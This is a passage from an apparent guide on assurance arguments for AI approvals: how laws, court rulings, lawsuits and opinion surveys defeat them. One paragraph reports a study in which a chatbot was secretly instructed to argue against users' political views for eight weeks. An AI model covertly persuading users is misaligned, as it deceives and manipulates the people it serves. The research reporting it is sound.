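That subclaim can become false without any new legislation. The regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter that meets this description in 2026 may be out of date by 2028. The developer therefore needs a monitored defeater as well as legal advice. It could, for instance, regularly test what share of known evasion methods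 still work and measure how quickly it corrects reported misuse.

The ban's existence also doesn't show that the harm has stopped. Shortly before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad category, and only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these pages too.

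### When a law is a poor guide to ethics

There are good reasons to withdraw ethical support from an unlawful use, even before considering whether the law is wise. Companies that comply could reasonably object to a competitor that exempts itself, and people may have relied on the law's protection. These reasons are strongest when legislators followed a fair procedure and the law respects the people it governs.

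An unjust law can strengthen the case for what it forbids. If a country where attempted suicide is a crime ordered AI assistants to report suicidal users to the police, the hypothetical assistant's rule of telling no one would be unlawful there. But users who confided in the assistant would then risk arrest, so they would have a better reason than before to want confidentiality. The company might argue that disobedience is justified, or it might withdraw from the country, which would leave users there without the assistant's help.

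Legislators also change rules for reasons unrelated to whether a particular use is acceptable. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had adequate AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus reduced this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, partly because the original duty burdened small companies. If a hospital approved Dora because its clinicians understood the limits of automated calls, the clinicians still need to understand those limits as well as before.

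The amendments weakened the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025, but the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that they rolled back nothing already in force. A team that relies on a summary can easily miss such a change, so it should read the amended article itself.

A repeal often doesn't change the ethical reasons for a ban. If the EU dropped the nudification ban to simplify its rulebook, the apps might become lawful again in some places, but the people in the pictures would have as much reason to object as before. A repeal is more informative when legislators publish evidence that a feared harm did not occur. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from its list of high-risk uses only if the Commission shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection. A removal on those grounds would be a good reason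 to reconsider an earlier doubt about that use.

The obvious place to look for a law's purpose is its recitals, which give the official reasons for it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The official reasons may not be why legislators voted for the law. Even so, the recitals are enough to show that one regulation can contain measures of very different ethical significance.

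### The postponed high-risk duties

The regulation that banned nudification apps also postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

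A company that sells CV-screening software and has not yet met these duties might sensibly have set a monitor in 2024 to mark the software as unlawful in the EU on 2 August 2026. That mark would have been wrong, because the EU postponed the deadline. The EU published the new dates only nine days before the old deadline, so the company would have had little time to correct the monitor.

A monitor based on the Commission's original proposal would also have been wrong. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Annex III duties start six months after it confirmed that the necessary standards were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final text keeps only the fixed date of 2 December 2027.

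The new date does not apply to every system. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the duties apply, later units of the same model are exempt until the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A useful monitor would therefore record when the first unit was put on the market, whether the design has changed and who the customers are, and someone would check the compliance date against the current text of the Act.

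The European Union postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and keeping the original date would have raised costs. These reasons do not suggest that job applicants need less protection than legislators thought in 2024, so the delay gives no extra support to an approval of a screening system that treats applicants unfairly. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the changes for weakening key protections, while industry groups wanted deeper simplification.

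A new law can also remove support for an approval by postponing a legal duty. Suppose that in October 2025 an employer decided to buy a CV-screening system due to go on sale in September 2026, partly because the seller would by then have a legal duty to train the system on data that met set quality criteria. The postponement removed that reason, and the duty may never apply to the system if the seller never significantly changes the design. The approval was well supported when it was given but lapsed in July 2026, even though the new law forbade nothing that the employer or the seller was doing. The team should state when an argument for approval relies on future legal protection, and should log any proposal to delay that protection.

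### The AI Act's own reviews

The AI Act also includes a schedule for its own review. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess once a year whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider wider changes, such as adding new areas to the high-risk list. A report on the Act as a whole is due by August 2029 and every four years after that.

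A team could put these dates in its calendar but should not rely on them for early warning. The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first assessment and published it on 20 May 2026. By then Parliament and the Council had already reached the deal that led to the nudification ban.

A finding that the lists need no amendment is also weak evidence that a practice is acceptable. The Commission considers a new prohibition only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, the current list does not cover it, and other EU laws leave a gap. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute harmful malware. The Commission decided that existing laws seemed to cover the risks well enough, which does not imply that such systems are ethically acceptable.

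To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission looks for a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Novelty or public concern alone is not enough. How much warning a team gets also depends on the procedure. A new prohibition requires legislation, but the Commission can add a high-risk use by a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council normally have three months to block.

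Part of the first assessment is relevant to the hypothetical assistant. One member state and several other respondents raised concerns about chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support. The European Commission found that most self-help chatbots outside medical device law did not fit any listed high-risk use, and decided to monitor them closely. These concerns are not yet a defeater, because the Commission has made no finding against the assistant's rule, but the company should log them and read the next assessment, due in 2026.

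Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, can close a case by making a company's commitments binding. It may reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, which is the legal counterpart to a lapse. It may also do so if the company breaks its commitments, or if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. That last ground corresponds to an approval that never had adequate support.

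### How much weight does guidance carry?

Guidance shows how a regulator interprets the law, and therefore how the regulator is likely to act, but it usually does not change what the law requires. In an assurance argument, guidance often supports the step from a fact about the system to the claim that the system is lawful. If the guidance changes, the team should attach an ordinary defeater to that step and check whether its interpretation still holds.

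Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Act's codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no such presumption. A change to a harmonised standard is therefore more likely than a change to a code of practice to leave a claim without support.

Developers can use draft guidance to find doubts about an approval, but not to settle them. When the nudification ban took effect, the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the developer of an image editor had to judge whether its safeguards were adequate without a final version. If a draft recommends a safeguard that the editor lacks, the developer should find out why. The explanation may reveal a real weakness, even if the recommendation is dropped from the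 final text. If the editor's safeguards appear to satisfy the draft, the developer should treat that as provisional.

When a regulator withdraws guidance, a team loses evidence for its interpretation of the law, but the withdrawal doesn't necessarily show that the interpretation was wrong. A legal subclaim that relied only on that guidance is unsupported until the team finds another basis, such as the statute or a lawyer's opinion. If the regulator publishes a replacement that contradicts the old text, the team has more reason to doubt its interpretation.

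A notice that guidance is under review is a weaker signal than withdrawal. The UK data protection regulator's guidance on assurance cases still carried such a notice in July 2026, more than a year after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law. The regulator warns in the notice that the text may change but does not identify the affected passages. It refers readers to a separate page for its plans.

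How much this matters depends on how a team used the guidance. Much of it explains how to organise claims, arguments and evidence, and a new data protection statute is unlikely to make that advice wrong. But a team that used it to interpret data protection law should compare its interpretation with the 2025 Act and bring forward its next review. The ICO expects an assurance case to show that a team has set up appropriate monitoring and reassessment, and that monitoring should cover the status of the guidance.

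### One claim for each place of use

The PRAISE pattern is used to judge whether a use is acceptable in a specified context, which includes where the system runs. A company that operates in several countries should therefore make a separate claim for each. If a new statute makes the assistant's rule unlawful in France, the claim for Canada is still supported.

A single claim for the whole EU may be too broad. The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material has an exception where national law provides a defence, and this exception may cover tests of whether a system's safeguards work. The same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

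When an approval lapses in one country, the team should still ask whether the reason applies elsewhere. If a country bans the assistant's rule because its own helplines are overwhelmed, the reason may be local. But a non-consensual nude image harms the person in it wherever they live, so a developer should record the EU ban as a legal defeater only for the EU and consider the ethical objection in every country where it offers the product.

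Foreign law can also show that a less harmful alternative is practical. Shultz and colleagues note that US and UK rules now require the removal of AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. If a platform meets the deadline in London but takes four days in Paris, it may not have broken a fixed time limit in Paris, but it can hardly argue that 48 hours is impossible. The people in the images then have a stronger objection to the delay than they had before the platform showed it could act faster.

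Dividing the argument by place of use also risks overlooking people who live elsewhere. Someone in Brazil can make a nude image of a woman in Germany who has never used the app. The claim for Brazil has to include her among the people who could reasonably reject it.

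## What does a court ruling show about an approval already given?

A court ruling can show that an approval was mistaken from the start, because judges usually declare what the law already required when the events took place. If a court rules in 2026 that a use of an AI system is unlawful, that use was normally unlawful in 2024 too, even if every lawyer the company consulted thought otherwise. A new statute rarely shows that an earlier approval was mistaken, because statutes usually change the law from a stated date onward.

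In *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered two occasions in 2017 and 2018 when South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in Cardiff. In August 2020, the judges applied their interpretation of human rights law to these events, which were more than two years old, and held that the police had lacked clear enough rules for the cameras. They did not decide whether the police had the policy document that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires, because the Act was not yet in force on either occasion.

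*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search software, points out that the authoritative interpretation of a provision can change while its text stays the same. A team that only watches for amendments will miss such a change.

A court ruling can mean that the subclaim "lawful here" was false from the start without showing that the assessors were careless. If they took good advice on a question that was still open, the approval had real support and lapsed when the court ruled, whereas an approval given without asking a lawyer never had adequate support.

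### Abrogation and annulment

In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo model the removal of legal rules in defeasible logic, a formal system in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Abrogation removes a rule from a certain date (*ex nunc*, "from now") and usually leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment removes the rule along with all its effects, including past ones (*ex tunc*, "from then").

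The logic needs two timelines to represent this, one running through successive versions of the legal system and the other running inside each version. In the notation of Governatori and Rotolo, *r*ᵗ@*t*′ is the content of rule *r* at time *t*, according to the version of the legal system at time *t*′. Last year's events stay the same, but lawyers who look back at them from today's version can get a different answer from the one they would have got then.

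Suppose that on 1 March 2024 a council starts using a tool that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. In June, the council stops a family's benefit because of a high score. On 1 February 2025, the rule that permits the tool ends.

| Question | If abrogation ended the rule | If annulment ended the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in June 2024: may the council use the tool now? | Yes | Yes |
| Asked in March 2025: was the council allowed to use it in June 2024? | Yes | No |
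| Asked in March 2025: may the council use it now? | No | No |

The family's position depends on the second question. After an abrogation, the council stops using the tool, but its decision to stop the family's benefit stands. After an annulment, that decision has lost its legal basis, so the council has to review every case in which it stopped a benefit because of a score.

Some of those decisions will still stand. In a chain of rules adapted from Governatori and Rotolo to fit the council, a high score leads to the label "high risk", the label leads to an investigation, and the investigation leads officials to stop the benefit. A separate rule stops the benefit of anyone who reports a well-paid job. If a court annuls the first rule, the label and the investigation lose their basis, but the benefit stays stopped for anyone who reported such a job.

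Another of their examples falls in between. A rule from 2006 classes anyone with an income under €5,000 as needy, which entitles them to a free council house. In 2007 a stricter definition replaces it, and needy people become eligible for medical aid. If the old rule is annulled, the right to the house is lost too. If it is abrogated, lawyers may argue that someone with an income of €4,000 keeps the house but can't use the 2006 classification to claim medical aid.

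Extending this to ethical approvals gives two kinds of defeat. Prospective defeat removes an approval's support from a certain date, while retroactive defeat shows that one of its premises was false all along. Statutes usually cause prospective defeat, and court judgments usually cause retroactive defeat, although legislators sometimes pass retroactive laws and courts sometimes limit how far back a ruling reaches. For each defeater, a team should therefore record both when it learned of the problem and when the problem began to apply, since the second date is needed to tell which past decisions to reopen.

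A court ruling that defeats the legal subclaim, like a statute that does so, leaves the acceptability claim unsupported but doesn't prove it false. Whether the use was also unethical in 2024 depends on the judges' reasons.

### SyRI and proportionality

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Officials linked files from several public bodies, covering up to 17 categories of data, and a risk model gave points for suspicious combinations. A total above a cut-off could lead to a "risk report" on a person. Civil society groups and two individuals sued the state.

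The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The ruling defeated the proportionality subclaim because the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

The court accepted much of the government's case, including that fraud costing hundreds of millions of euros created a pressing social need to act. But the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges couldn't verify its description of SyRI as a simple decision tree. People could have a risk report in the register for up to two years without knowing it, and it was hard to see how they could defend themselves.

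Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of low social status or an immigration background. It found that nobody could check whether the safeguards prevented this, but it did not find that it had happened. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the subclaim that SyRI was proportionate was false, and the subclaim that it did not discriminate was only unsupported.

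According to The Hague District Court's press release *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the ruling left the legislation with no binding effect. The government decided not to appeal, but the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* records that the responsible minister still intended to explore risk models in social security. The court had not ruled them out. It also left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* suggests that a court might approve a similar system if the government made it more transparent.

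An ethical argument for a secret risk model would have been weak even before the court case, because a resident who can't find out whether or why officials suspect them has a strong reason to reject the arrangement.

### Bridges and adequate safeguards

The *Bridges* ruling on South Wales Police concerned the same article of the Convention, but the police failed a different part of the test. The force had used live facial recognition about 50 times, checking an estimated 500,000 faces against watchlists of 400 to 800 people. The Court of Appeal held that police officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. This finding defeated the subclaim that adequate safeguards were in place.

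The judges upheld the subclaim of proportionality, agreeing with the lower court that the potential benefits were great and the effect on Edward Bridges, the campaigner who brought the case, was minor. In The Hague, by contrast, the judges found SyRI disproportionate and did not decide whether its legal rules were clear enough. Both rulings could carry the headline "court rules system unlawful", and a team that read only the headline could easily repair the wrong part of its argument.

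The police also lost on equality. The lower court had excused them because nobody had suggested, when they began testing the software in April 2017, that it might discriminate. The Court of Appeal held that they should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether it did, although it noted that there was no clear evidence of bias. Assessors therefore can't always defend an old approval by saying that they knew of no problem, since they may have had a duty to look for one.

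The court issued a declaration on the points Bridges won, and the police did not appeal. A declaration states the legal position and doesn't by itself undo an arrest or any other past decision.

### SCHUFA and the human decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. An agency like this might argue that it only supplies a number and that the lender makes the decision. The distinction matters because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

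On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument for some uses of the scores in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily. The ruling defeated the subclaim that a human makes the decision, so Article 22 applied to the agency. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court had never interpreted the article before.

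The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), the German court that referred the case still had to examine whether national law provided a suitable exception. The ruling also does not imply that the scores were inaccurate.

Lenders' reliance on a score can change even if the software does not. Loan officers who once read each file may start to follow the score when they are busy. A bank that approved a scoring system because "our staff decide" could monitor how often staff depart from the score, and whether they have the time, information and authority to do so. The rate of departures is not enough on its own, because a manager could raise it by telling staff to overturn a few decisions at random.

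### What a win in court leaves open

In September 2024 London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy on live facial recognition. It allows the cameras only in hotspots for crime or missing persons, for security operations, and for searches based on specific intelligence. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area.

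Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had wrongly matched with his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. In April 2026 the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They held that the policy contained the criteria that had been missing in South Wales, so it did not leave decisions to the whim of individual officers.

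The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or developed their concerns about discrimination into a legal challenge. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, adds that the court did not rule on whether the police had reused watchlists at different locations, because that concerned how the police applied the policy.

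The police can therefore cite the judgment to rebut the claim that their rules are too vague, but not to show that their use of the system is proportionate, fair or ethically acceptable.

The judges also declined to consider permanent camera systems, such as one recently installed in Croydon, because that would have been speculation. Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the force planned to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Anyone claiming those cameras are lawful would need support beyond this ruling.

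### What the events in a lawsuit are worth

Most lawsuits never reach a judgment, so a team also needs a policy for the earlier stages of a case. The following grading is a proposal, not established practice.

| Event | What the team learns | Response in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Somebody is making an allegation in court | Log it; attach a defeater if it raises a credible doubt that the argument missed |
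| Refusal to dismiss | The law may offer a remedy if the alleged facts are true | Recheck any step that assumed the claim had no legal basis |
| Settlement | The parties preferred a deal to a trial | Keep any open doubt open; look for admissions and changes in practice |
| First judgment | How a court has decided the points argued before it | Update the matching subclaims; note that an appeal is possible |
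| Application to appeal | The losing side disagrees | Keep the result for now; plan for a reversal |
| Final judgment | The outcome will probably stand | Settle the matching legal defeaters and check past decisions |

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went through the first three stages. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots in federal court in Florida, alleging that the chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. The lawsuit gave companies with similar products a serious reason to question their own safeguards, but at that point the court had made no findings about any company's safeguards.

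In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage, a US judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law could then provide a remedy. She also declined, for the time being, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, a holding that would have helped the company claim constitutional protection. Her ruling weakened any argument that relied on such protection, but it did not decide what had caused the boy's death.

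In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided the question. Companies settle strong claims to avoid losing, but they also settle weak ones to avoid legal costs and publicity. A settlement is evidence of wrongdoing only to the extent that companies settle strong claims more often than weak ones, and outsiders who don't know the terms can rarely judge that. Another company would be wrong to treat the allegations as either proven or refuted because the case ended.

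State authorities can also bring such cases. For example, eight US state attorneys general might sue a chatbot company, alleging that it presented its product as safe when it was not. Attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue, so their allegations may be better informed than a private plaintiff's. But many are elected and benefit from publicity. If all eight rely on the same evidence, their allegations should not count as independent confirmation of one another.

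The company behind the hypothetical assistant can test how its own assistant responds to users in danger, and read the complaints it has received, without waiting for other companies' cases to end. This might take weeks, whereas a lawsuit can take years. If the tests show the failure that the plaintiffs describe, the company should sustain the defeater against its own approval, whatever the courts decide about other companies' products.

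The London case shows that an admission can be better evidence against a policy than a settlement payment. The police paid Thompson, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy, which was in force when officers stopped him, so no court ruled on it. But the police had accepted that parts of it were not clearly expressed.

A change of policy during a lawsuit is harder to interpret. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* credits the legal challenge for the new rules. But according to Holgate and Farbey, the police decided in March 2024 to review the policy, about ten weeks before the claimants filed. The filing can't have prompted the review, although it may have influenced the result.

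### Judgments under appeal

In September 2019 the lower court dismissed every part of Bridges's claim, but eleven months later he won his appeal on three of five grounds. Until then, the first judgment was the best authority available on whether the cameras were lawful, so a police force would have been wrong to ignore it, but also wrong to treat it as final.

Teams can't simply leave the question open, because appeals and other challenges can take years. The UK data protection regulator fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2022, and in October 2026 the company was still contesting the fine, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

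A sensible default is to follow the latest judgment unless a court has suspended it, and to record which subclaims depend on it. Page notes that Thompson intends to appeal, so the London police should mark "our rules are clear enough" as true but dependent on the current ruling. Meanwhile, they should be reluctant to do anything that would be hard to reverse if they lost the appeal.

An appeal may also leave part of a judgment intact. Suppose a court finds that a hospital never told patients they were talking to a machine, and that this breached a statute. If the hospital appeals only on the meaning of the statute and wins, that legal objection to the approval no longer holds. But the finding that patients weren't told still stands, and the hospital has to address it in its ethical argument.

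### Rulings from other countries

Lawyers call a ruling "persuasive" if a court may take it into account but doesn't have to follow it. A persuasive ruling can raise a doubt worth investigating about whether a system is lawful in another country, but settling that question requires a separate claim there.

A foreign ruling casts the most doubt on an approval when both countries use the same legal test. The Netherlands and the UK are both bound by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Dutch and English judges both drew on *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, a European ruling about police retention of fingerprints and DNA. The Hague District Court acknowledged that the facts of that case were not comparable with those of SyRI, but used the ruling's general remarks on data protection. A British welfare department with a secret risk model should likewise take the SyRI judgment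 seriously, although British courts don't have to follow it.

*SCHUFA* has more force within the EU, because national courts must follow the Court of Justice when they interpret the same regulation. A UK court may consider the ruling but is not bound by it. The Florida order in *Garcia* has much less legal weight in Europe, since it depended on US product liability law and the US Constitution.

Facts that come out in a foreign lawsuit can matter even where that country's law doesn't apply. If internal documents in a US trial showed that a safeguard failed in long conversations, a company using the same safeguard in France would also have reason to test it.

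## When does a shift in public opinion count against an approval?

A shift in public opinion counts against an approval when it reveals a good reason to object that the assessors missed, or one that has become stronger since they finished. Without such a reason, the shift shows only that fewer people accept the system, not that it is less ethically acceptable. Surveys are still worth running, because many people who object to an AI system will never complain or go to court.

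### What to ask, and whom

Answers to a question like "How much do you trust AI?" have little bearing on whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. Someone who distrusts AI because it threatens their job may still agree with the hypothetical assistant's rule of telling no one when a user's life seems to be in danger, while someone who likes AI may be appalled by it.

Questions about trust can also miss a problem with a particular product. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, these users trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did, but they were slightly more likely to say it felt biased and slightly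 less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

A survey about the assistant should therefore describe its rule, explain what users and families could each lose, and ask respondents whether they find the rule acceptable and why. It should include enough people from the groups most affected, such as users who have confided in the assistant during a crisis, bereaved families and helpline workers.

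Some surveys cover specific uses of AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures whether it changes minds, not whether people regard it as legitimate. The paper studies legitimacy in the US and the UK with a two-by-two experiment, which varies two things independently. A team could use the same design for the assistant, varying whether the listener is an AI or a human volunteer and whether the listener tells no one or alerts a relative. If respondents object just as much when a human volunteer tells no one, they are objecting to the confidentiality, not the AI.

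### One group inside the average

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people, 50 of whom have been in a crisis. In the first survey, 40% of respondents object to the rule, including 20 of those 50. A year later, 40 of the 50 object because the assistant's advice has turned out to be useless at night, and nobody else has changed their mind. Objection has doubled among the people who know most about the problem, but the overall figure has risen only from 40% to 42%, which could easily be chance.

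Publishing the results for each group would help, but 50 people are too few to detect anything except a very large change, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Recruiting a separate sample of, say, 400 people from each affected group would be better.

Even that won't reveal an objection that only a few people in the group have reason to make. The PRAISE definition depends on whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the use, so somebody has to read the comments, where one well-argued answer can matter more than the percentages.

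### Is the change larger than chance?

Two surveys of different people will rarely give exactly the same result, even if opinion hasn't moved. The usual test divides the change by the amount of random variation to expect. For two surveys of *n* people each, with objection at *p*₁ and then *p*₂, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the average of the two shares. If objection rises from 40% to 46% in surveys of 1,000 people, *p* is 0.43, the expected variation is 0.022, and *z* is 0.06/0.022, or about 2.7. Statisticians conventionally call a change significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time if opinion had stayed the same.

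That formula assumes a simple random sample. Most real surveys are less precise, because they recruit people in clusters or give some answers extra weight to match the population. A design effect of 1.5 means that the variance is one and a half times as large, as if only 667 people had answered. To allow for this, the team divides *z* by the square root of 1.5:

| Rise in objection | *z*, simple random sample | *z*, design effect of 1.5 |
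|---|---|---|
| 40% to 42% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 40% to 44% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 40% to 46% | 2.7 | 2.2 |

A rise to 44% is not significant on either calculation, but that doesn't show that opinion is stable, because the surveys may be too small to detect a change. Even if objection has truly risen by six points, two surveys with this design will give a significant result only about 60% of the time.

Repeated testing causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose the company repeats its survey every three months for three years and compares each of the 12 results with the first. Even if opinion never moves, the chance of at least one "significant" change is about 32%. Requiring a *z* of about 2.9 each time would bring that chance below 5%, but the company would then ignore the rise to 46%. A larger first survey also helps, because every later result is compared with it and an unluckily low first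 figure can make many of them look like rises.

This arithmetic cannot correct for a change in the question. "Should an assistant keep what users tell it private?" and "Should an assistant stay silent when a user may die?" describe the same rule, but they would probably get very different answers. The company should keep the wording, question order and recruitment method the same each time. It can also give a random half of the respondents a second wording. If objection rises by a similar amount in both halves, the wording is unlikely to be the cause.

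A statistically significant change may also be too small to matter. With 100,000 people in each survey, a rise from 40% to 40.5% gives a *z* of about 2.3. In the chatbot experiment, the covert arguments had a statistically significant effect on attitudes to basic income, but it was 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues think an effect of this size could still matter in a close election. How much a change matters depends on the stakes, which *z* doesn't measure.

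### A trigger in two steps

These difficulties suggest a two-step trigger. First, a measured shift in public opinion starts a deliberation. What happens to the approval then depends on the reasons the deliberation produces. This is a proposal, as no published assurance method includes such a trigger for opinion.

For the first step, the company might set the threshold at a rise of six points in the general survey, or ten points in a sample of 400 people from any affected group. With a design effect of 1.5, both thresholds correspond to a *z* a little above 2. If opinion never moved, the general survey would still have about a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm at some point in the 12 repetitions. That is tolerable because a false alarm at this step leads only to some meetings.

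When a shift in public opinion crosses the threshold, the company should open a review, as it would for a newly adopted law. The shift should not by itself add a defeater to the argument, because a month of unfavorable opinion could then suspend an approval before anyone had given a reason. The company can run another survey with new respondents during the deliberation.

In the second step, people from the affected groups meet those responsible for the argument and examine why opinion moved. What they find determines the response:

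| Finding | Response in the argument |
|---|---|
| People misunderstood the rule | Correct the information, and check whether the company caused the mistake |
| A fact in the argument is wrong or out of date | Attach a defeater to the subclaim that relied on it |
| The assessors left out a group or a harm | Attach a defeater to the claim that they considered everyone affected |
| People now rank the same values differently | Attach a defeater to the bridging premise if the new ranking has good arguments behind it |
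| Nobody can give a reason | Keep the approval, record the shift and survey again |

The fourth row will cause the most disagreement, because the deliberators must ask whether a user who spoke in confidence could reasonably object to the new ranking.

Some arguments for approval depend directly on what people think. If a hospital approved Dora partly because patients were comfortable talking to it, a survey that found most of them uncomfortable would refute that part of the argument, whatever their reasons.

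A company could abuse the second step by deliberating for a year and concluding that the public is confused. This would be harder if the company had to publish the most common objections in the respondents' own words and answer each one. Objections should also be able to start a deliberation when the percentages haven't shifted, because some groups are too small to shift them.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

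For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants did not read. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

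The 80% depends on how the model interpreted the rules, so it is not quite a measure of support for them. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected its rankings. This could have made the rules appear more popular than they were.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which its staff reviewed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise, lists what happened to three of them:

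- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.
- Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale.
- A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change until it had better safeguards.

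These decisions roughly followed the two steps proposed above, since the survey raised the questions and OpenAI settled them on the basis of reasons. The refusal of tailored political content illustrates this. A participant who compares four answers to one request can see which is most useful, but not what would happen if a campaign sent out ten million of them. OpenAI notes that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing, for example, erotica against the safety of children. However, it didn't show participants its final proposals, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that the company kept the final decision.

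OpenAI announced the erotica feature in October 2025, then shelved it indefinitely the following March after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In testing, OpenAI had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. But Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider retreat from risky consumer features towards business customers. A company can have both ethical and commercial reasons for a decision, and only the ethical ones belong in an ethical argument.

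The written explanations were as useful as the rankings. OpenAI tried two ways of turning the answers into proposals. A researcher who read the answers inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation. An automated method missed this, though the company behind the hypothetical assistant would need to know it.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, later published about 15,000 criteria that participants had used or written themselves. They also made a short version with at most four compatible criteria for each request, which they warn "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it.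 Neither preference appears in the short version, so a team looking for objections should start with the full set.

### Finding a baseline

To detect a shift, a team needs an earlier survey that asked the same question. General surveys of attitudes to AI are unlikely to have asked about one assistant's rule, so the team will usually have to run its own on or near the day of approval. OpenAI asked its questions only once, so its exercise can't show a trend. But it published the data, and anyone could put the same requests and answers to new participants. OpenAI may do so itself, since *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

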